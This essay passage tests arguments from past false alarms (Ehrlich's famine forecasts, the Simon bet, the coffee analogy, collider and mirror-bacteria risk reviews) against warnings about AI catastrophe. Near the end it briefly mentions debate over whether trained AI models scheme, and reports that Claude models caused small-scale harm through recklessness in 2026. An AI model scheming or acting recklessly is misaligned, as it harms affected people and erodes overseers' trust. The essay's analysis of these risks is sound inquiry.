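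Ehrlich had reasons for this. In rich countries, parents had chosen to have fewer children as industry replaced farm work, but he saw "no sign" of the same change in poor countries. More than 40 per cent of people there were under 15 and would soon have children. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of gains in food production in developing countries, and in 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich also knew about the Green Revolution, the spread of new high-yielding wheat and rice, but thought it would give the world "a decade or two" at best.

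### What happened

| Measure | Around 1968 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | More than 8 billion today |
| Population growth per year | 2.1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Children per woman | About 5 | Fewer than 2.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per year | 13 | 10 by the late 1980s |
| Share of people who are undernourished | 33 per cent | About 16 per cent by 2010 |

While the population more than doubled, average calorie consumption per person rose by 24 per cent. The World Peace Foundation keeps a database of famines that killed more than 100,000 people. Its *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* reports that such famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970, or about 1.3 million a year, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, or about 170,000 a year.

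Those figures leave out children who die of malnutrition in ordinary years, whom Ehrlich did count. In 2009 he suggested that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. That averages 5 to 7.5 million a year over forty years, which is below the minimum of 10 million a year he had forecast for the 1970s. Ehrlich also said the death rate would rise substantially, but it fell. The death rate is a clearer test because it doesn't depend on what counts as starvation.

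Famine has not disappeared. HumanProgress's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* quotes an estimate of over a million famine deaths from 2020 to 2023. The World Peace Foundation describes a worrying resurgence, and famine in Sudan is likely to add to the toll.

Ehrlich's forecast failed because three of its premises were wrong. He assumed that food production was close to its limit, but farmers kept raising yields. He did not see how anyone could feed India if it gained another 200 million people by 1980, yet by 2010 it had almost 1.2 billion people, nearly three times as many as in 1960. He assumed that fertility in poor countries would stay high, but the growth rate of the world's population peaked in 1968, the year his book came out. He also assumed that nobody could adapt in time.

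Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes how much adaptation can reduce famine deaths. Similar weather caused famines in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s. The first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second about half a million, partly because China had built better transport by then and relief could arrive quickly.

The same history casts doubt on Ehrlich's premise, which he hardly discussed, that famine comes from an overall shortage of food. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, in the decade he had named, although the food available per person had not dropped significantly. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and on one account panic buying and speculation then pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. Our World in Data attributes most of the deadly famines of recent decades to war and the abuse of political power.

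### The bet with Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on his views. Simon thought that when a material runs short, its price rises, which leads people to use less of it, search for more, invent substitutes and recycle, until it is cheaper than before. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. On paper they bought $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay them any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price, and they would pay him any fall. Over the next decade the world gained more than 800 million people, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

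Several researchers have since asked whether Simon was lucky. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reran the bet on each metal for every decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. An earlier study by Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, described in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, found that Ehrlich would have won in 61 per cent of 98 overlapping ten-year periods. When HumanProgress measured prices in hours of blue-collar work instead of dollars, Simon won in 54 per cent of the periods, and in 70 per cent when wartime years were excluded. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* used a wider basket of 42 commodities and found that Simon would still have won in the 1980s and 1990s, but that China's rapid growth drove prices up after 2000.

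Measuring prices in dollars or in hours of work affects who wins the bet, because wages rose much faster than prices. Prices in hours show whether people can afford more metal, while inflation-adjusted dollars come closer to showing whether metal has become scarce. Long-run prices favour Simon on either measure. Our World in Data finds that the prices of the five metals have barely changed since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

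Simon's victory in his bet with Ehrlich is weak evidence that he was right about resources. Suppose he had a 60 per cent chance of winning the ten-year bet if he was right, and a 45 per cent chance if Ehrlich was. His victory should then raise an undecided person's confidence in his view only from 50 to about 57 per cent. The bet also concerned metals, whereas Ehrlich's most famous forecasts were about food.

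Ehrlich later proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that he expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, the area of tropical forest and deaths from AIDS. Simon declined, and said it was like betting on the condition of the running track instead of the athletes' times. He had a point, since some of the trends, such as cropland per person, can worsen even as people's lives improve. But he would have lost on eleven of the fifteen. A critic who cites the first bet as proof that predictions of disaster are always wrong should mention this one too.

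### Which premises carry over to AI

The overpopulation parody is supposed to show that the case for worrying about AI has the same faulty premises. The table compares the two arguments.

| Step | Overpopulation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of people will keep doubling. | The abilities of AI will keep growing. |
| 2 | Food production cannot keep up. | Methods for controlling AI cannot keep up. |
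| 3 | Nobody can adapt in time. | Nobody can adapt in time. |
| 4 | So hundreds of millions will starve. | So AI will cause a catastrophe. |

Both versions of step 1 extend a measured trend, and the overpopulation version shows that such a forecast can soon fail even when the measurements are good. But population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children. Companies and their customers want more capable AI, so its growth is unlikely to slow for a similar reason, though it could slow for others.

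Simon's optimism is most relevant to step 2. People in a hungry region pay more for grain, which rewards anyone who can grow it or bring it there. AI companies have a similar reason to fix faults that annoy their customers, and they do fix many. The incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that spent heavily on preventing one would protect its competitors' customers as much as its own, and might get nothing in return. So Simon's argument gives some grounds for expecting ordinary faults to shrink, but has little bearing on rare disasters that would harm everyone.

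Farmers could also see when they were failing. A poor harvest in one country was a warning to others, and farmers in India could try a method that had worked in Mexico. People can learn about AI in this way as long as its failures are visible and local. Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize disagree about whether they will be.

Step 3 applies completely to the claim that AI will kill everyone whatever people do, but not to the argument for acting on an unprecedented risk, which has the opposite premise, that action now can make the catastrophe less likely. The parody fails the test of equal premises when it is used against that argument.

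The conclusions also differ in strength. Ehrlich said that vast famines *would* happen. Someone in 1968 who had read about the failed harvests and put the chance at 20 per cent might have been reasonable. Events in the 1970s refuted Ehrlich's prediction but could not refute that estimate. The parody therefore works better against people who are nearly certain of an AI catastrophe than against those who think it has a modest chance.

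Critics can also draw a lesson from the policies Ehrlich supported. He endorsed a plan to stop sending food to countries that were too far behind to save, and named India as one. He also supported compulsory sterilisation of Indian men with three or more children. At the end of the book he admitted that his forecasts could be wrong, but argued that his measures would be good for humanity anyway. He was wrong about that, because without the famine he predicted, ending food aid to India would have starved people who in fact lived. People who argue for precautions against AI likewise have to consider how much harm those precautions would do if the danger turned out not to be real, and a ban on all advanced AI would do far more harm than a requirement to test it.

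### Coffee and halibut

Many people who mention overpopulation in arguments about AI reason only that people worried then and were wrong, so the people who worry now are wrong too. They don't compare the premises of the two warnings, so any other false alarm would support their argument equally well. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared a version on social media in which kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, but coffee turned out to be safe, and so will AI.

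Scott Alexander replied in 2024 with a parody in which he argued that AI is a kind of fish because he had once heard of somebody who wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish.

The halibut parody passes all three tests. It uses the same inference, from one person's mistake about one subject to the opposite conclusion about another. Everyone agrees that halibut are fish and that AI is not. A defender of the coffee argument could object that AI is more like coffee than like halibut, since AI and coffee were both novelties that frightened people. But the argument then needs the premise that frightening novelties usually turn out to be safe, and a single case can't establish that.

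Alexander looked for better readings of the argument and found problems with each. One reading is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument using overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that the world has never ended, but neither of those alarms was about everyone dying. Alexander adds that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, and lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A sceptic would probably answer, as one reader of his essay did, that nobody predicted these far enough ahead to count.

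Alexander also considered whether the coffee example might be a small piece of evidence, to be added to others. Someone who argues that Russia will win a war may mention its good tanks without claiming that they settle the matter. Alexander answers that it depends on how the speaker found the example. Suppose history contains a hundred alarms. A speaker who looks for a false one will find it whether ten or ninety were false, so the example is not evidence for either number. If the speaker had picked an alarm at random, it would be nine times as likely to be false in the second case as in the first.

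For every false alarm, someone can name a danger that people took seriously too late. Alexander's list includes tobacco, lead in petrol, global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the rising tension in Europe before the First World War. "People worried too little about tobacco, so they are worrying too little about AI" is as bad an argument as the one about coffee, and it leads to the opposite conclusion.

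### Rutherford and Szilard

Alexander then noticed that people who share his concerns about AI make the same kind of argument. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms. Less than twenty-four hours later, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell tells this story to people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander had liked the story, but he admits that a hostile critic could summarise it as "one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible". Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual-motion machines.

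The story about Rutherford refutes the claim that whatever an eminent scientist calls impossible will never happen, and the story about coffee refutes the claim that whatever frightens people is dangerous, but hardly anyone makes either claim. Alexander thinks such examples can make people only slightly humbler, by reminding them not to be 100 per cent certain.

A little doubt may matter more for someone who is certain that AI is safe than for someone who is certain of disaster. If both drop to 98 per cent confidence, the first gains a reason for precautions, while the second should want nearly the same precautions as before. But the story about Rutherford doesn't show that the chance of disaster is as high as 2 per cent. It shows only that the chance is above zero, as is the chance of an alien invasion.

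### The list behind the example

The best defence of the coffee argument is that coffee stands for many false alarms the audience already remembers. Alexander suggests that mentioning coffee may remind people of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so of how often people worry about nothing. Russell's story may likewise remind people of other confident predictions that something, such as a flying machine, could never be built.

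Lists of failed alarms already exist. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno Optimism* (2019) describes Pessimists Archive, a podcast about past fears of new inventions. People blamed the telephone for ruining social life, the bicycle for various illnesses and the novel for corrupting the young. The psychologist Steven Pinker called the podcast "invaluable" for putting panics about technology in perspective.

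To support a conclusion about AI, such a list would have to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible to show. A collection of unjustified fears, such as Pessimists Archive, can't show it however long it gets, because it leaves out the justified ones by design.

The alarms on the list would also have to resemble the AI alarm in ways that affect whether an alarm is true. The fear that novels corrupt young readers is about morals, and the people who spread it weren't novelists who had become worried by examining their own work. One reader proposed a narrower rule, that most threats turn out to be empty when the people describing them gain from being believed. The rule is sensible for dealing with salesmen, and it gives a reason to be careful with AI companies, whose products sound more impressive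 if they might be dangerous. It is harder to apply to an academic such as Bengio. Counting the cases the rule covers also requires choosing a reference class, which raises other problems.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* tells how de Strata, who preferred books copied by hand, pleaded with the Doge of Venice to ban the printing press, and the Doge ignored him. Failed campaigns like this are evidence that opponents of a popular technology seldom stop it. But a warning can be ignored and still be correct, as the early warnings about tobacco were.

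### Alarms that were partly right

The coffee example may not even be a failed alarm. Kings had good reason to worry about coffee houses because, as Alexander noted, people organised revolutions in them, including the English one of 1688 and the French one a century later.

*The doomers were right*, an October 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, extends this point to other standard examples. Critics said television would damage people's ability to read complex works, and the essay argues that television and then the internet did so. Socrates said writing would weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem. On this view, the people who gave these warnings were often right about what would happen, and later generations count them as wrong because those generations don't mind the results.

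The cases are not equally convincing. Plenty of people still read difficult books, and television's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the twentieth century. But the essay identifies a fault in the usual lists, which record whether people now approve of an invention rather than whether the prediction came true. A reader of the essay explained the difference as a drift in values, in which a new technology changes people and they come to prefer the world it made.

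This point is relevant to some warnings about AI, such as the complaint that students who rely on chatbots will stop learning to think. That complaint might be true even if nobody regrets the change in fifty years. As another reader observed, the point is much less relevant to warnings of extinction. Nobody would be left to get used to an extinction, and predictions of deaths are easier to check than predictions of a decline in morals or memory.

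### Why technological apocalypses recur

In April 2026 Ben Landau-Taylor gave a more ambitious account of past alarms in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. He argues that popular fears of technology destroying civilisation began after the First World War and have hardly stopped since. These fears have included bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

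He finds much the same sequence each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then write a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully label as such. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the account without the labels. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument. One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. Its authors had to add a note at the top explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032.

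Landau-Taylor's main charge is that every one of these alarms leaps from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". This is a better criticism than merely pointing out that earlier alarms failed, because readers can check whether the leap is justified. It applies to the first premise of the argument for acting on an unprecedented risk, that the event may come within decades. He thinks forecasts of superhuman AI rest on little more than a shared feeling among experts. That description is less fair than it was a few years ago, because METR and the companies now measure how much work AI systems can do. But Ehrlich also had good measurements, and he correctly predicted that the population would soon double but was wrong about what would follow. A defender of the warnings therefore needs evidence for the step from capable AI to catastrophe, as well as for how quickly capable AI is arriving.

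If Landau-Taylor is right that people have an appetite for such stories, the popularity of a warning is poor evidence for it, because the warning might well be popular even if it were false. He accepts that the appetite doesn't make the warning false, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

His list also mixes several kinds of failure. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, and Landau-Taylor credits some of these early prophets with foreseeing this. In other cases, people heard a warning and removed the danger. He writes that pollution in wealthy countries is now mostly under control because governments required industry to install scrubbers and other equipment in the 1970s, and that manufacturers have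 replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, and some people remember the warning as a false alarm.

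The year 2000 computer bug has a similar reputation. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. They feared this would cause systems at banks, power stations and airlines to fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

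Counting every warning that wasn't followed by a disaster as a false alarm overstates how many warnings were groundless, and the error grows as people prevent more disasters. Suppose that of a hundred warnings, sixty are groundless and forty are about real dangers, and that people act in time to prevent thirty of the forty disasters. Ten warnings are then followed by disaster and ninety are not. Someone who counts all ninety as false alarms will conclude that 90 per cent of the warnings were groundless, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

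Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence. The evidence is strong for ozone. Scientists understood the chemistry and had measured the damage before the treaty, and the recovery followed the fall in emissions. The evidence is less clear for the year 2000 bug. One reader of Alexander's essay had expected serious trouble because roughly half of small businesses, about a quarter of the economy, had done nothing to prepare. They came through almost unharmed, and he still isn't sure why. Another reader suggested that many of them used standard software that the makers had already repaired. If so, repairs still prevented the trouble; otherwise, the danger was smaller than the experts thought, although some of the repairs may have been essential.

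Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who wrote *The Population Bomb* with him, have also said that warnings like theirs led people to take preventive action. This may be true of some family planning programmes, but it doesn't excuse the failed forecast, because Ehrlich had said that hundreds of millions would starve despite any crash programme. The new wheat and rice that did most to avert the famines he predicted were already growing in Asia when he wrote the book.

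## Unprecedented risks in physics and biology that were investigated

Readers could compare Ehrlich's forecast with earlier famines, but the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider a danger without precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the risk.

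### Atmospheric ignition

Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think the air would not burn, and in 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation. A nuclear fire spreads only if each newly heated region of air releases more energy than it loses. Collisions between nitrogen nuclei release energy, and the air loses it mainly through electrons, which take up some of the heat and radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without keeping the reaction going.

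Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, that two nuclei react whenever they touch. This gives each nucleus an effective target area of about 2 barns (a barn is the unit physicists use for areas this small). The largest target area that experimenters had found when firing neutrons at nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn.

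Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which the physicists found disquieting. But to reach the worst temperatures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, using all the energy from roughly 1,500 tonnes of fissile material. The bomb tested in July 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

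The physicists concluded only that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", and they asked for further research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Eight years later, weapon designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, seriously underestimated the energy of a bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to release the equivalent of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the physics in general, but they had left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the fuel, and those reactions supplied most of the energy.

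Exaggerating every number in a calculation does not protect against omissions. The ignition calculation was less vulnerable to them because it set an upper limit instead of predicting what would happen. Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, so an overlooked reaction between them could not have made reactions more frequent. They also looked for missing reactions, such as those involving hydrogen in steam from a heated ocean.

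### Black holes and strange matter

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In a letter to *Scientific American*, a reader asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but raised the possibility that the collider might produce "strangelets". He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" too, but newspapers were soon asking whether the machine was safe.

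A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, particles that ordinary nuclei lack. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, Jaffe and Busza, to investigate. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* identified four requirements for such a disaster and judged each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm. The lumps would have to carry a negative charge, since positive ones would repel nuclei. The collider would also have to be able to make them, although its collisions are so hot that they should melt any strangelet.

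This turned a vague fear into four claims that physicists could examine separately. It also relied on incomplete theories of strange matter, so the reviewers looked for evidence that did not depend on those theories.

### The cosmic-ray argument

They found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives the clearest figures, which are for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva.

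1. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions between protons over its planned life.
2. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision at least as violent when it hits the atmosphere.
3. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so some 250,000 arrive every second.
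4. Over 4.5 billion years, this adds up to more than 3 × 10²² collisions, or about 100,000 times as many as the LHC would produce.
5. The Earth still exists, so the LHC's collisions will not destroy it.

The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays striking it have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10³¹.

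The last step of the argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates moves very fast and may fly straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel out, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth and grow.

Ellis and colleagues close this gap by considering where black holes made by cosmic rays would stop. One with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. A neutral one might pass through both, but it could not pass through a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers observe many old ones. In theories where the black holes would grow too slowly to destroy the stars, they would also take billions of years to harm the Earth.

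Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost immediately, so all of this is needed only if that expectation is wrong. Stephen Hawking predicted the evaporation, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to confirm it.

The argument about black holes also had to change between the two reviews. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers argued that gravity between the colliding particles was far too weak, at about 10⁻²² times the strength needed. By 2008 some physicists had proposed extra dimensions of space in which gravity might become strong at the LHC's energies, so the weakness of gravity was no longer enough of an argument by itself.

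For strangelets, the best evidence came from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But this evidence would not be enough if strangelets formed only in collisions between gold nuclei, and only at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made that assumption in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* and relied instead on collisions in space, whose strangelets would have drifted into new stars and blown them up. Others answered that a strangelet might decay before reaching a star but still survive long enough to do damage at Brookhaven.

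Jaffe and colleagues wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions." The reviews could not prove that disaster was impossible, but they did show that anyone who still feared the colliders had to believe several strange things at once, with no evidence for any of them.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Some of the resulting probabilities were extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the CERN review, spoke of a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The paper objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

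Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters is

> P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1 in 1,000 even if it is.

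| | Argument sound | Argument flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Chance of catastrophe in that case | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Contribution to the total | about 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a safety argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. One argument about strangelets took around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that something is wrong. After RHIC had been running for five years, two researchers noticed an actual error in its safety case, which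 had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Suppose the theory of evaporating black holes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, the argument from dense stars has a 1 in 100 chance of failing too. The chance that both fail is then 1 in 100,000. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total chance falls to 1 in 100 million. Ord and colleagues praise the work behind the CERN review for layering arguments in this way. They still wanted more analysis before the LHC started, but CERN went ahead.

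The hardest number to choose is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, just as a mistake in a bridge's design proof doesn't mean the bridge will fall. Ord and colleagues admit that people have little idea what this number should be for the LHC, but think it would be bold to put it below 0.15 per cent without an argument.

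Their reasoning can be parodied. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so by the same formula people should never drop pencils. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. The parody fails the test of equal premises, because someone had at least described how a collider might cause a disaster. But the reply also shows that the formula alone isn't enough to estimate the risk. Whether the leftover risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion depends on how plausible the mechanism is, which only physicists can investigate.

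### From Asilomar to mirror bacteria

Biologists have faced similar decisions without an argument as strong as the cosmic-ray one. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the most worrying experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

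The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the danger. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments were not to go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as researchers gained experience and the feared harms did not appear. The participants didn't have to know whether the fear was justified before resuming work, because they could start with experiments in which a mistake would do little harm.

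This approach is much riskier for an organism that might be impossible to recall. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth nearly always uses the same one. Its proteins are left-handed and its DNA is right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Two of the scientists recall in Think Global Health that some members of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were warning against.

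Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets partly by the shape of their molecules, so both might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. Many antibiotics might not work on it either. It would have trouble digesting most food, but it might survive on nutrients that have no handedness. The bacteria could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop them. The scientists could think of no use for mirror bacteria that would justify the risk. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, they recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence shows that the fear is mistaken. They wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

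Some biologists disagree about the danger. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, David Perrin of the University of British Columbia says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that a workshop in September 2025 produced a long list of open questions, and that one participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

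Several institutions have acted anyway. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Participants at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. There was still no moratorium in February 2026. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has since called for international "red lines".

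Scientists disagree about where to draw such lines. Many see the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell's protein-building machine, as the crucial step toward mirror life. Some would ban it, while others want to use it to make drugs outside cells. There is still time to decide, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years.

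As far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never occurred in nature, so biologists have no counterpart to the cosmic-ray evidence. But they can test some of the feared effects safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Little would be lost by waiting for the results, because hardly anyone wants mirror bacteria for their own sake.

### Is there an answer of this kind for AI?

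Critics of AI warnings sometimes say that people also feared the collider. If they mean only that the fear of AI is groundless because the fear of the collider was, their argument is no better than the one about coffee. The collider is a more useful example than coffee because physicists worked out how the disaster would have to happen and found evidence against it. But that evidence concerns protons and dense stars, so it doesn't show that AI is safe. A critic who wants to use the comparison has to work out how an AI disaster would have to happen and give evidence against that.

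Some people think they have at least a partial argument that catastrophic risk from AI is low. METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low mainly because the models were not capable enough. Similarly, the first atomic bomb was far too small to heat the volume of air needed to ignite the atmosphere. Belrose and Pope argue that the way engineers train networks makes scheming very unlikely, which, if true, would rule out one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The founders of Mechanize expect AI to stay moderately powerful for a long time, so that people can correct faults as they appear.

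These answers cover less than the collider reviews did. METR's judgement applies only to the July models, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues found that the air would not burn at any temperature, so their finding also applied to bombs that nobody had yet built. Evidence that an AI was not scheming would not rule out harm through recklessness, which Claude models caused on a small scale in 2026.

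Others deny that such an answer exists yet. Stuart Russell thinks specifying a machine's objective is still an unsolved problem, and Cotra doubts that good test results show a model to be safe. Nothing more capable than people at everything has ever existed on Earth, so AI also has no equivalent of cosmic rays to observe.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials, only expert judgement. The paper argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when a decision can't wait, and that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. This is a good reason to investigate a warning but weaker evidence that the warning is right, because the *Challenger* engineers could point to a particular part, the rubber seals in the boosters, and to damage on earlier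 flights.

Sceptics can fairly make a similar complaint about AI. Physicists could refute the strangelet fear because it was precise enough to have four requirements. If someone warns only that a very capable system would find some way to win, no observation like the Moon's survival can be used to check the claim. The warning then goes unrefuted partly because it is vague, and those who issue it should say which capabilities and motives a catastrophe would require, so that others can test for them.

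The formula from Ord and colleagues is also useful here because it raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones, but changes moderate ones little. Suppose someone has an argument that gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, is 60 per cent sure that it is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent. The overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 61 per cent. If the argument instead put the risk at one in a billion, the overall estimate would be about 2 per cent.

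In Philosophy Now, Leben suggests that the black-hole fear may be too implausible to need considering, while AI catastrophe is plausible enough to consider. But he argues that the danger from AI is cancelled out by the possibility that humanity might go extinct because it lacked an advanced AI that could have saved it. He counts both losses as infinite, so the decision depends only on AI's ordinary benefits, which favour building it.

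When losses are finite, the dangers of building AI and of never building it need not cancel out. If building it carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction and never building it carried a 1 per cent risk, building it would be the more dangerous choice. Leben also considers only two options, building AI and never building it. People could instead build it later, after more research, and waiting would add little risk unless a disaster that only AI could prevent happened in the meantime.

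## Reference classes and what survival so far shows

The physicists who studied the colliders could reason from cosmic rays and old stars. Forecasters without such evidence often look for similar past cases, called a reference class, and count how many ended badly. The share that ended badly is the base rate.

### Forecasting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a group that was writing a school course on decision-making. Its members, including an expert on such courses, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A few minutes after giving his forecast, the expert tried to recall how other groups had fared. He said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's group went on to take eight.

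Kahneman told this story in a 1993 essay with Dan Lovallo. Kahneman and Lovallo say people take the "inside view" when they forecast from the details of their own plan, and the "outside view" when they instead use the statistics of similar cases. Given equal skill, they argue, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

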